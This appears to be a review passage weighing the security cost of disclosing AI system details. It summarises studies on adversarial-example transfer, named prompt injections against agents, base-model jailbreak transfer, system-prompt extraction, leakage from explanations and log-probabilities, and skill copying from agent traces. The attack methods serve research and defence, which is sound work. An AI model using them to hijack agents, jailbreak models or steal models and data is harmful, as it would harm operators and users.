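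For VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, disclosing that the target model is defended doesn't help an attacker who already knows the error rates, even with the payoff that Fenaux and colleagues used. Defended models have a lower error rate than undefended ones whether the attacker's surrogate is undefended (15.68% instead of 85.55%) or defended (29.47% instead of 29.82%). The defender therefore has no reason to run an undefended model, and an attacker who knows these rates will use a defended surrogate without being told, which raises the defended model's error rate by 13.79 points.

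The ImageNet defender could also publish its probabilities without losing anything. If it announced that it picks a model at random for each image and runs an undefended one 21.53% of the time, an attacker could still expect 36.07% with either surrogate. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies the same for any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and each has a finite number of options. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the probabilities are part of the design and the model picked for the current image is the key. Fenaux and colleagues find that disclosure hurts the defender because in their disclosure game the defender has to commit to one model.

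The defender would have to get the probabilities right, though. If it ran the undefended model more than about 22.7% of the time, an attacker who knew this could use an undefended surrogate and push the error rate above 36.41%. The defender would then do better to always use the defended model and disclose this.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on both collections. Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, and the average gain over all 18 was about 0.24 points. When the attacker could choose the attack as well as the surrogate, disclosure gave no gain on CIFAR-10 and a gain of 0.18 points on ImageNet.

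They also compared this attacker with one who could use only undefended surrogates. Allowing defended surrogates raised the error rate by 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet. So knowing that defended surrogates work, which anyone can now learn from the paper, helps an attacker much more than knowing whether a particular model is defended.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that revealing even this one fact can harm security. That is true in their game, but the harm is small and they report no error bars for it. The game also assumes that the attacker knows the whole payoff table. A less sophisticated attacker who always used undefended surrogates would gain the full 6.40 points on ImageNet if a disclosure prompted him to switch. Few operators would want to run an undefended model a fifth of the time to save a third of a point, especially if they also had to worry about attackers who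 can send repeated queries.

### Names in prompt injections

The hidden instructions in an indirect prompt injection may be more convincing if they address the AI agent by name or appear to come from its user. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much knowing such details helps an attacker. It simulates workplaces, bank accounts and similar environments, with 97 tasks for an agent, such as paying a bill. Combining these tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 security tests.

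For this comparison they attacked GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, with a message claiming that the agent had something important to do first, and changed only the names in it. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) repeated the comparison with the same model on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using attacks meant to make the agent email the user's personal data to a stranger.

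| Names in the message | Success in 2024 | Success in 2025, banking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| "The model" and "the user" | 45.8% | 12.69% |
| Correct user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Correct model | 44.8% | 14.25% |
| Both correct | 47.7% | 16.79% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |

In 2024, attackers who wrote "the model" and "the user" succeeded 45.8% of the time, and knowing both names raised this by 1.9 points. Knowing only the model's name slightly reduced success. Using both correct names raised success by 24.5 points compared with using a wrong user name, but that comparison overstates the effect of disclosure because an attacker who doesn't know the names can use the generic terms instead of guessing.

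The 2025 gain was larger, at 4.1 points, but probably comes from very few cases. That study's main experiment paired 16 banking tasks with four versions of the attack, for 64 pairs. If the comparison of names used the same pairs, 4.1 points would be fewer than three of them. The 1.9-point gain in the 2024 test is about 12 cases out of 629. Either gain could be due to chance.

Using wrong names halved the attack success rate in the 2024 test but made little difference in the 2025 test. An agent has good reason to ignore a message addressed to someone else, which may explain the drop in 2024 but not why the effect nearly disappeared in 2025. The 2025 test used only banking tasks and had a much lower success rate to begin with, so there was less room for it to fall.

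These results suggest that naming the model in a bill of materials gives little help to someone who only copies the name into a message. They are weaker evidence about current attackers. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed messages had stopped working on frontier models by mid-2025, whereas attackers who adapted to the defences they faced raised their success rate against twelve of them from nearly 0% to over 90%.

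### The base model

A model's name can be much more useful if the attacker can learn from it which surrogate to use. Many companies build their products by fine-tuning an open model, which means training it further on their own data. A company may keep its fine-tuned model private, but anyone can download the open model and use it to prepare attacks.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether jailbreaks prepared on a base model also work on its fine-tuned descendants. They took eight open chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and fine-tuned each on five public datasets of general instructions, programming tasks or mathematics problems. Without a jailbreak, the fine-tuned models still refused nearly all harmful requests. The simulated attacker knew the base model but couldn't query the fine-tuned model while preparing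 the attack.

The first experiments used GCG, an established attack that automatically searches for text to add to a harmful request. Jailbreaks prepared on the target's own base model consistently transferred better to the target than those prepared on an unrelated model. This is the study's clearest evidence that knowing the base model helps an attacker, because only the surrogate model used to prepare the jailbreaks changed.

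Their main experiment gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. They counted an attack as successful if it worked on both the model used to prepare it and the target. The averages over the eight base models are:

| How the attacker prepared the GCG jailbreak | Average success |
|---|---|
| On the fine-tuned target itself | 50% |
| On the target's known base model | 22% |
| On a group of models, without knowing the base | 13% |

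The 9-point difference between 22% and 13% only approximates the effect of knowing the base model, since preparing a jailbreak on a group of models is a somewhat different attack from preparing it on one. Results also varied widely between base models. For targets based on Qwen 2.5, knowing the base raised the success rate from 2.8% to 30.0%. For targets based on the smaller Llama 2 model, the attacker without this knowledge did better, succeeding 40.2% of the time compared with 24.4%.

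Tan and colleagues then designed a new attack for someone who knows the base model. It succeeded 76% of the time on average, more than GCG achieved with full access to the target. The best attack they tested that didn't use knowledge of the base averaged 17%. The 59-point gap reflects both that knowledge and a better attack, so disclosure doesn't account for all of it. But it does suggest that a published fact can become more useful to attackers as they find better ways to use it.

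The new attack also used information that a real attacker might lack. Tan and colleagues guided it with four other models that they had fine-tuned from the same base and with the same training settings as the target. An outsider would have to guess those settings, so the models he fine-tuned might resemble the target less closely.

A company could try to protect itself by describing its product as "based on an open-weight model" without naming the model. This would help most against an attacker who gets only one attempt. An attacker with repeated access could prepare a jailbreak on each of the popular base models and try them in turn, so hiding the name would slow him down but might not stop him. Tan and colleagues propose a lightweight defence that they say reduces the transfer of jailbreaks from a base model to its fine-tuned version without making the fine-tuned model less useful. A company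 that used it would have less need to keep the base model's name secret.

### System prompts

Some developers now publish their system prompts. Anthropic includes the prompts for its Claude apps in its release notes, and xAI has put prompts for its chatbot Grok in a public code repository. Readers can check what the company has told the model to do, such as whether to avoid a political topic, but attackers can also look for gaps in the rules.

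The usual reply is that attackers can get hidden prompts anyway, by getting the model to repeat them. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a study of 14,904 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions. The study found 92.2% of them vulnerable to this extraction.

If that is typical, publication adds little to what attackers can already learn. Suppose reading a prompt raises the success rate of some other attack by $g$ percentage points, and a share $r$ of attackers would extract the prompt if the developer didn't publish it. Publication then raises the success rate by $(1-r)g$ points on average, which is 0.8 points when $g=10$ and $r=0.92$.

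This is only an illustration, because 92.2% is the share of custom GPTs that were vulnerable, not the share of attackers who would succeed. Many custom GPT creators have no security team, so extracting a prompt from a large company's product may be harder. Extraction can also produce an incomplete or partly invented prompt, and the operator may notice the attempts. An attacker who reads a published prompt gets the exact text without alerting the operator.

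The reply is also much weaker for systems that outsiders can't use. An attacker who wants to plant an injection in an email for a company's internal agent may have no way to query that agent first. In that case, $r$ could be close to zero, and publishing the prompt would give the attacker nearly the full value of knowing it.

That value depends on what the prompt contains. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* distinguishes secrets, policies and the details of how a model connects to its tools. The pharmacy from the earlier example could publish the rule that its assistant must refer questions about overdoses to a pharmacist. Patients benefit from knowing the rule, and an attacker could discover it anyway by asking about an overdose. A description of the prescription lookup tool, including the exact commands it accepts, would do little for patients but might help someone write a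 more effective injection.

A privacy filter could remove those commands, or a password, from the published copy of the prompt, but not from the copy that the model reads at the start of every conversation. If attackers can extract that copy, the pharmacy has to remove the password from it too.

The extraction figures measure how often prompts leak, not how large $g$ is. Measuring $g$ would require the three-group experiment described earlier, with the system prompt as the document. Attackers who aren't given the prompt should be allowed to try to extract it, since real attackers would.

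## Explanations and confidence scores released with and without filtering

An operator who returns confidence scores or explanations discloses something new with every answer, whereas a system prompt is a single document. Attackers can choose the questions, and these outputs can reveal who was in the training data, how the model works and, in some cases, private facts about the person who asked.

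### How an explanation carries information

Many explanations give each input feature a number for its influence on the answer. The simplest way to compute these numbers is to take the gradient, which measures how fast the model's output changes when each feature changes slightly. Suppose a bank's model turns an applicant's features $x$ into a probability of repayment $p$, using learned weights $w$ and a constant $b$:

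$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}},\qquad \nabla p=p(1-p)\,w$$

The gradient's direction reveals the weights' relative values, which helps someone copy the model, and its size reveals how confident the model is. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 when $p=0.6$ but 0.0099 when $p=0.99$, so the gradient is about 24 times smaller at $p=0.99$.

Training pushes a model's decision boundary (here, the line between approval and refusal) away from the training records, so models tend to be more confident about those records than about new ones. High confidence, and therefore a very small gradient, is weak evidence that a record was in the training data. In this simple model, though, $p$ already determines $p(1-p)$, so if the bank returns $p$, the size of the gradient adds nothing to what the attacker knows about membership.

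### Differential privacy for transparency reports

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, asked whether an organisation could explain its automated decisions without exposing the people in its data. They measured a feature's influence by replacing its values with random ones and checking how a result changed. For example, a moving company's software approves 20% of female applicants. Randomising the applicants' gender makes no difference, but randomising their ability to lift weights raises the number of women hired by 20%, which shows that the software is using strength rather than gender.

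They protected such reports with differential privacy, in the stricter form where $\delta=0$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. The limit is 2.72 with $\varepsilon=1$ and almost 3,000 with $\varepsilon=8$.

The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$, the sensitivity, is the most that one record can change the result. The probability density of this noise falls by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ over a distance of $\Delta$. Changing one record shifts the result by at most $\Delta$, so it changes the density at any point by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$.

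Most of the influence measures average over everyone in the data, so they need little noise. In the census data that Datta and colleagues used, with about 32,600 people, a sensitivity of $2/n$ and $\varepsilon=1$ give a typical error of 0.006 percentage points. Reports that compare a minority with everyone else need more noise, because their sensitivity is 2 divided by the size of the minority. Datta and colleagues treated a report as useless if its error exceeded 0.5 percentage points, and put the chance of this at 13% for a racial category with 271 people. Their own formula for the noise gives about 51% for that category and 7% for one with 1,039 people. For the 10,771 women in the data, the chance is negligible on either calculation. Reports about discrimination may therefore be least reliable for the people most at risk of it.

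Differential privacy also limits membership inference. If an attack wrongly identifies a share $\alpha$ of non-members as members, it can correctly identify at most $e^{\varepsilon}\alpha+\delta$ of the members. With $\alpha=0.1\%$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, the limit is 0.27%. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 8 gives 298%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%. A developer who advertises differential privacy without stating $\varepsilon$ therefore tells readers very little about the protection it provides. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's guidance on judging such claims.

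Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) note in *SoK*, a review of 25 attacks that use explanations, that explanations computed only from a model trained with differential privacy keep the guarantee for the training data. The guarantee doesn't cover the person who asked for the explanation, whose record may never have been in the training data, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model.

Suppose a bank's linear model gives half a point for each £1,000 of income, and the average income is £30,000. An applicant's report shows that income added 10 points to their score compared with the average. Anyone with the report and these figures can work out that the applicant earns £50,000, even if the report omits the income itself. "Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values" (Luo et al., 2022) describes attacks of this kind on reports from Google, Microsoft and IBM services. The remedy is to treat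 each report as personal data and restrict who can read it.

### The first membership tests

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether explanations reveal who was in the training data. The simulated attacker received an explanation for each record and classified the record as a member of the training data if the explanation's numbers varied little from feature to feature. Half the records were members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They ran 100 attacks for each of six datasets.

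Gradient explanations leaked membership on two of the datasets, one of shopping histories and one of hospital stays in Texas. The attack failed on two image collections because gradients varied widely from image to image. It also failed on census records and diabetic patients' records, where the models were about as accurate on new people as on their training data (85% on both for the census model). The Texas model was 98% accurate on its training data but only 52% on new patients. This gap is a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training records that don't apply to others. In further tests, the attacks worked better on models that had overfitted more.

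Perturbation-based explanations instead alter the input many times and observe how the answer changes. Shokri and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the answers for altered copies. Neither helped the attacker do better than guessing. They suspected this was because the altered inputs look unlike any real data, and the model's behaviour on them may have little to do with its training records. If so, these explanations are private partly because they describe the model badly. The test of LIME was also small, with 1,000 training records per model, and in that setting even the gradient attack failed on the shopping data.

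Attackers who combined explanations with the model's predictions and its loss, a measure of its error on each record, did no better than those who used only the most informative of the three. In these tests, explanations helped little or not at all if the attacker already had a better source.

Explanations that justify an answer by showing the training records that influenced it most revealed much more about the training data than other types did. When someone queries the system with a record from the training data, the explanation often includes that same record. For data with many features, Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost the entire training set from such explanations. People from minorities were especially exposed, because unusual records tend to have more influence.

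### DeepLeak's attack

For several years, the distinction between the two kinds of explanation seemed to offer practical advice. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, still described perturbation-based methods as comparatively resilient to membership inference. Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, found substantial leakage from both kinds. They tested 15 methods in four families:

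- **Gradient-based:** eight methods, including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.
- **Perturbation-based:** Occlusion hides parts of an image, SHAP divides the credit for an answer among the features, and Anchors looks for a small set of features that fixes the answer.
- **Representation-guided:** Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ use the activity of a network's inner layers to produce a heat map.
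- **Approximation-based:** LIME fits its simple model, and ProtoDash selects representative examples.

The target models classified images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). All three had overfitted badly, with at least 99.7% accuracy on their training images but only 45% to 77% on new ones.

The attacker saw only the explanation, not the model's answer or confidence score, but knew the target's architecture and had part of its training data. The attacker trained a surrogate on that data, such as 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and then trained a second model to tell explanations of those images from explanations of images from a different source. Ben Hmida and colleagues ran the attack 20 times and kept the best result, which they describe as a worst-case audit. In an earlier version, in which both sets of images came from the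 same source, the attack identified at most 0.52% of members.

A further test measured the share of training images (members) that the attack identified while wrongly flagging no more than 0.1% of non-members. Random guessing would identify 0.1% of members. On CIFAR-10, the attack identified 10.38% of members with the default version of SmoothGrad and 10.26% with LIME, the two methods that had seemed safe in the earlier tests. The SmoothGrad result amounts to about 5,200 of the 50,000 training images, with at most 10 of 10,000 non-members wrongly flagged.

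The headline result, that default settings leaked "up to 74.9% more" than previously reported, comes from a comparison with a 2024 attack by Liu and colleagues, which used confidence scores as well as explanations. Ben Hmida and colleagues don't show how they calculated 74.9%, and their results vary too much to give one overall figure. Across the seven explanation methods both teams tested, the new attack's average detection rate was 2.5 percentage points higher on CIFAR-10 and 14.1 points higher on GTSRB, but 5.1 points lower on CIFAR-100. The largest increase was for Integrated Gradients on GTSRB, from 1.7% to 43.52%. But GTSRB had only 1,500 non-members, so the attack could wrongly label only one of them a member, and the rates depend heavily on a few images.

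The attack still worked when the attacker had none of the target's training images, though on CIFAR-10 the average detection rate for the seven methods fell from 6.4% to 5.2%. Knowing the architecture mattered more for some methods. When the surrogate had a very different architecture, DenseNet161, detection fell to 0% for three of the six methods tested (from 16.08% for Deconvolution) and rose slightly for the other three. A surrogate based on ResNet-18 did nearly as well as one with the target's architecture, so an attacker who could test several architectures might not need the system card.

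These results don't isolate the marginal effect of explanations, because Ben Hmida and colleagues didn't run the same attack with confidence scores alone and then with explanations added. Few studies make a clean comparison, according to Oksuz and colleagues. Liu and colleagues used explanations to choose which pixels to alter, but a version that chose regions without explanations also did much better than older attacks. One preprint did compare an attack on brain-wave recordings with and without counterfactual explanations, which show a nearby input that would have received a different answer. Accuracy was 77% with them and 58% without.

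### Why some explanations leaked more

Ben Hmida and colleagues attribute the leakage to explanations that are sparse, with most of the influence in a few features, that contain extreme gradient values, or that change a lot when the input changes slightly. They inferred these causes mainly from how leakage changed when they adjusted the methods' settings.

The paper concludes that gradient-based methods leak most, but Anchors, a perturbation-based method, had the highest leakage on two of the three datasets (45.44% on CIFAR-10 and 80.8% on GTSRB). An operator therefore can't rely on a method's family to predict how much the method will leak.

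The role of overfitting is less clear. Ben Hmida and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-100 model to raise its accuracy on new images from 45% to 80%, and report that the attack's success fell by only 0.2% on average. The average fall in their published figures is 2.1 percentage points, mostly because Grad-CAM++ dropped from 18% to 6.12%. Leakage from the other methods hardly changed, which supports their view that the explanation method itself matters. But they didn't test a model that performed equally well on training data and new data, like the census model on which the earlier attacks failed.

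### Clipping, masking and noise

Five of the 15 methods have no settings to adjust, so Ben Hmida and colleagues filtered their explanations in three steps. Here is an invented explanation that gives five pixels the influence values 0.90, 0.02, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.03:

| Step | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Replaces anything above 0.50 with 0.50 | 0.50, 0.02, 0.15, 0.50, 0.03 |
| Masking | Replaces anything below 0.05 with zero | 0.50, 0, 0.15, 0.50, 0 |
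| Noise | Adds a small random number to each value | 0.53, −0.04, 0.11, 0.48, 0.02 |

Clipping hides the extreme values that can separate members from non-members. Masking removes faint but consistent patterns, and noise blurs the differences that remain. The researchers recommend applying them in this order, but in their test on traffic signs, noise alone reduced detection to 0.13% for one method and 0% for another, so clipping and masking could add little protection.

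For the other ten methods, they searched for safer settings, many of which made the explanations less precise. SHAP, for example, leaked less when it divided an image into fewer regions, and Occlusion leaked less when it hid larger areas. The main reported reductions in leakage therefore come from both kinds of filtering.

Ben Hmida and colleagues also compared their filters with differentially private training, which limits each training record's influence and adds noise during training. The table shows the share of members identified on CIFAR-10.

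| Method | Default | Filtered explanation | Differentially private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 10.38% | 0.84% | 0.19% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.88% | 0.34% | 0.70% |
| Deconvolution | 16.08% | 0.18% | 0.52% |
| SHAP | 5.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Anchors | 45.44% | 14.16% | 41.79% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 6.70% | 1.44% | 0.80% |
| LIME | 10.26% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
| ProtoDash | 14.90% | 0.00% | 13.84% |

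Filtering the explanation left less leakage than private training in 25 of the 45 combinations of method and dataset, private training left less in 18, and two were ties. Filtering also avoids retraining and leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, whereas private training reduced it by 2.5% to 10%. Private training used values of $\varepsilon$ between 8 and 10, which give no useful limit on leakage at a false accusation rate of 0.1%, so the leakage that remained is consistent with the privacy guarantee.

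Ben Hmida and colleagues acknowledge that the filters have no formal guarantee. They chose the settings that worked best against their own attack, and a different attack might find patterns the filters leave in place. Oksuz and colleagues note that attackers can combine repeated noisy explanations. If an operator adds fresh noise to every reply, averaging 100 replies to the same question reduces the noise by a factor of ten. Reusing the same noise for the same input would prevent this.

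Filtering either explanations or confidence scores also doesn't protect the other. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test in which a defence called MemGuard disguised the confidence scores but left the explanations alone. With four explanation methods, an attacker could still rank a random member of the training data above a random non-member 87% to 89% of the time.

### How DeepLeak's utility figures fit together

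A reduction in this leakage means little without a measure of usefulness, because an operator could eliminate the leakage by replacing every explanation with a blank image. Ben Hmida and colleagues report cutting leakage by 46.5% to 95% with an average utility loss of no more than 3.3%.

They measured utility by the largest change in an explanation when the input changes very slightly. They call this sensitivity, but it differs from the sensitivity in Datta and colleagues' formula, so "instability" is a clearer name here. They treated higher instability as lower utility.

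Instability increased in only eight of the 45 combinations, by an average of 3.3%. The largest increase was 8.36%, for VarGrad on CIFAR-100. In the other 37, instability fell or stayed the same, with an average fall of 31.5%. Ben Hmida and colleagues give the average reduction as 64%, which doesn't match their table. They also say leakage fell by 46.5% to 95%, but the reductions in the table range from 53.8% to 100%.

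Most of the filtered explanations had lower instability than the originals, but this doesn't show that they were more useful. An explanation scores well if it stays the same, whether or not it describes the model correctly, so a blank image would get a perfect score. The researchers considered a second measure, infidelity, but dropped it because its values ranged from 10 to 100 for some methods and from 1,000 to 40,000 for others.

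The results are good evidence that simple filters can defeat this attack, but weak evidence that the filtered explanations remain useful, because nobody tested whether a doctor or loan applicant could still use them to understand why the model gave its answer.

### Copying a model from its scores

Scores and explanations can also help someone copy a model. For the bank's model, an exact score gives the attacker a linear equation:

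$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+b$$

With 20 features, the model has 20 weights and a constant, so an attacker can calculate all of it from 21 suitably chosen queries. If the bank returned only "approve" or "refuse", the attacker would need many more queries to find where the answer changes. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out this difference in the number of queries in 2016, and researchers later copied a commercial email filter using scores that it exposed.

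Rounding is the simplest filter for a score. A score rounded to 0.93 could be anything from 0.925 to 0.935, which puts the left side of the equation anywhere from 2.51 to 2.67. The attacker then needs extra queries to average out the errors. Most customers would lose little, since few decisions depend on the third decimal place.

### Copying a model from its explanations

Gradients can save even more queries. If an explanation is the gradient of a linear model's raw output, $w\cdot x+b$, one reply contains every weight. Oksuz and colleagues report that Milli and colleagues (2019) extended this to neural networks and proved that, under certain assumptions, around $h\log h$ gradient queries are enough to recover a network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $h$ units, whereas an attacker who receives only labels needs at least around $dh$.

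In an experiment with handwritten digits, a copy of a model reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. For larger networks, the reduction in queries was closer to tenfold. Gradient queries are more efficient partly because a label naming one of ten digits carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while a gradient for a 28-by-28-pixel image contains 784 numbers.

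Explanations help an attacker less if the attacker already has exact scores. The attacker can then estimate a gradient by changing one pixel at a time and recording the new score, which takes 785 queries for such an image. In this case explanations mainly reduce the number of queries needed, so they matter most when an operator charges for queries or limits them. Oksuz and colleagues point out that some attacks therefore still work even if the operator stops returning explanations.

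The same review describes MEGEX, an attack that used gradient explanations to copy a CIFAR-10 image classifier without real training images. It reached 81.13% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, while the version without explanations needed 20 million. Most operators would still notice 2.5 million queries from one customer.

DTMEA makes a cleaner comparison between copies trained on predictions alone and copies trained on predictions plus explanations. Adding explanations raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and up to 9.25 points on CIFAR-10.

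Counterfactual explanations also help attackers copy a model, because they reveal where its decision boundary lies. In one study of census data, the copy's predictions matched the target's about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries.

Ben Hmida and colleagues didn't test their filters against copying. In another study covered by the review, researchers slightly altered explanations to stop an attacker from copying image classifiers, but this changed the copies' accuracy by only 0.49 to 0.65 percentage points.

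### Log-probabilities from language models

A language model gives every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Some providers return the logarithms of these probabilities, which customers can use to judge the model's confidence.

The logits come from the model's last layer. They equal $Wg$, where $g$ is the list of $h$ numbers that the rest of the model produces for a prompt, and $W$ is a table of weights with one row per token and $h$ columns. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and $h$ is 2,000, each full set of logits contains 100,000 numbers but is always a combination of the same 2,000 columns of $W$. Someone who collects slightly more than 2,000 sets can detect this limit and so learn $h$, the model's width. The sets also reveal $W$, apart from an unknown change of coordinates,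 but they don't reveal the rest of the model.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) applied this idea to commercial systems. According to the paper, no known production model returned all the logits. Providers offered only the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens, which amounts to a privacy filter. But some also let customers add a chosen amount to a token's logit, to encourage or ban particular words. OpenAI allowed this for up to 300 tokens, with amounts from −100 to 100. A customer could raise a token's logit until the token appeared in the list, correct for the added amount, and repeat this for other tokens to recover the full set of logits.

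Providers later restricted their interfaces. Refusing requests that combine the two features closes this route. Each feature looks fairly harmless alone, so a review that checks one output at a time can easily miss the problem. A provider that deliberately left the model's width out of its system card could still have disclosed it through the interface.

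## Agent execution traces released raw and redacted

An execution trace covers every step an agent took to reach an answer, while a confidence score or an explanation covers only a single answer. A raw trace of the invoice-paying agent from the earlier example might contain the supplier's account number, the agent's errors, and the company's rule for when a payment needs a second approval.

Operators release traces because a final answer doesn't show how the agent reached it. Customers want to check what the agent did with their files, and engineers need to find out why a run failed. Some traces go to the public, others only to a customer or an outside engineer. Withholding parts of a trace makes it less useful. For example, *AgentTracer* (2026), a method for tracing a prompt injection back to the text that caused it, works less well without the agent's reasoning.

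A reader can misuse a trace to copy the operator's methods or identify people in the data. Researchers have tested both kinds of misuse by giving attackers raw and filtered versions of the same traces. This design is close to the direct test described earlier.

### Copying an agent's skills

A skill is a package of instructions, scripts and reference files that tells an agent how to do a specialised job. A skill for valuing companies, for example, might contain a bank's own formulas and thresholds. *REDACT* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) tested whether outsiders could rebuild such skills from execution traces, and whether a filter called RedAct could prevent it.

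The researchers collected 154 skills from public repositories, treated them as private, and paired them with 75 long tasks in seven fields, including chemistry, finance and software. An agent with the skills did the tasks, and its traces served as the released material. The copier had no access to the skill files, the agent's weights or its system prompt.

The copier then attempted the same tasks under four conditions: with no skills, with the true skill files, with raw traces, or with redacted traces. Six commercial models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families took the copier's role, with five runs each. The copier used the traces in one of three ways:

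- **Extraction:** a model writes a new skill file from the traces.
- **Evolution:** several agents write a skill file and revise it, learning from failed runs as well as successful ones.
- **Retrieval:** the copier sees similar traces as examples while it works.

The main measure is the step success rate, the average share of a task's automatic checks that a run passes. Normalized skill transfer (NST) expresses the copier's gain as a share of the gain from having the true skills:

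$$\text{NST}=\frac{s-s_{\text{none}}}{s_{\text{true}}-s_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $s$ is the copier's step success rate, $s_{\text{none}}$ is the rate with no skills and $s_{\text{true}}$ is the rate with the true skills. Skills evolved from raw traces gave a rate of 73.7%, so the transfer was

$$\frac{73.7-68.0}{76.5-68.0}=\frac{5.7}{8.5}\approx 67.1\%.$$

With redacted traces the rate was 66.3%, and the transfer was $-1.7/8.5=-20\%$.

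| What the copier had | Steps passed | Skill transfer | Tasks fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 68.0% | 0% | 45.2% |
| True skills | 76.5% | 100% | 58.1% |
| Raw traces, extraction | 73.5% | 64.7% | 53.9% |
| Raw traces, evolution | 73.7% | 67.1% | 52.0% |
| Raw traces, retrieval | 71.8% | 44.7% | 50.1% |
| Redacted traces, extraction | 67.5% | −5.9% | 46.1% |
| Redacted traces, evolution | 66.3% | −20.0% | 44.0% |
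| Redacted traces, retrieval | 65.5% | −29.4% | 43.4% |

For evolved skills, publishing raw traces therefore improved the copier's performance by 5.7 percentage points over publishing nothing, and by 7.4 points over publishing redacted traces. A negative transfer means the copier would have done better to ignore the traces. Vague instructions may have distracted the models from methods they would have chosen themselves. However, the smallest deficit is only half a point and could be due to chance.

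The filter was less effective on the 17 hardest tasks than it was on average. On those tasks, extraction from raw traces raised the step success rate from 51.3% to 57.8%, and extraction from redacted traces raised it to 56.1%, so the filter removed only 1.7 of the 6.5 points gained. The overall average with redacted traces fell below the baseline because the redacted skills made the copier worse at easy and medium tasks, where it needed little help. A real copier could avoid that loss by using those skills only on hard tasks. The other two methods gained nothing from redacted traces at any level of difficulty.

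Publishing more traces may also weaken the protection. In a test of retrieval with Claude Opus 4.6, a copier that saw one redacted trace at a time fully solved 47.8% of tasks, and one that saw eight solved 52.5%. The same model solved 49.8% with no traces.

The harm in this experiment is the loss of trade secrets. Nobody hijacked the original agent or made it misbehave, and the results give no evidence about whether traces make prompt injection easier.

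### How RedAct rewrites a trace

The skill's owner runs the filter because the filter needs access to the private files. A language model reads the task and the skill files and lists the details to protect, such as formulas, thresholds, tool choices and methods for checking results. A person then merges duplicates.

Next, a language model rewrites the agent's messages. It replaces the listed details with general descriptions but keeps the order of the steps, the evidence of tool use and the final results. The software rejects the rewritten trace if its format is invalid or the final answer is missing.

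In one example, an agent analyses whether a lake is warming. The raw trace includes the name of the trend test (Mann-Kendall) and how the agent groups the possible causes and compares them using factor analysis. The redacted trace shows only that the agent wrote and ran scripts for a trend analysis and a driver analysis. Both traces include the results that the lake warmed by about 0.088°C a year and that heat accounted for 53.21% of the warming.

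The filter rewrites the agent's messages but only shortens the tools' replies. In the lake example, the redacted trace still contains a table of factor loadings, from which a statistician could recognise the method. Across the benchmark, the filter removed 70.6% of the protected items.

Rewriting the traces reduced transfer far more when it used the list of protected details. For extraction with Claude Opus 4.6, transfer calculated from the published step success rates was 77.4% with raw traces, 51.6% with traces rewritten without the list, and −36.6% with traces rewritten with it. A general instruction to make a trace less specific therefore left the copier with most of the benefit.

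### What an auditor can still see

Xu, He and Fung report that final answers, tool names, output fields and the file paths needed for checking remained at 91.0% to 96.6% of their original levels after redaction. But these counts don't show that an auditor could find a mistake. Two people rated 50 redacted traces for usefulness in an audit, giving an average score of 6.48 out of 10. On their scale, 5 to 6 means a reader can roughly tell what the agent did but can't locate concrete errors, and 7 to 8 means the workflow is clear but some details are missing.

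An auditor also can't tell which parts of a trace the filter changed. The rewriting model's instructions forbid words such as "redacted", so a step it made vague looks as though the agent wrote it that way.

Some released traces contain steps that never happened. RedAct can add a watermark, which is a harmless action or phrase that a model trained on the traces is likely to repeat, so the owner can later test a suspected copy for it. Two simple watermarks appeared in 93.6% to 100% of test runs by models trained on them, with false alarms in at most 1.9% of runs by models that weren't. One of the two inserts an environment check and an invented result. This fake step helps prove copying, but an auditor would want to know which actions were real.

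An operator could instead publish only final answers. Xu, He and Fung define this option and argue that it removes the context an audit needs, but they didn't measure how much a copier would gain from it. It might not always be the safer choice, because the final answer in the raw lake trace names the statistical methods, while the redacted version leaves them out.

### Copying from a single trace

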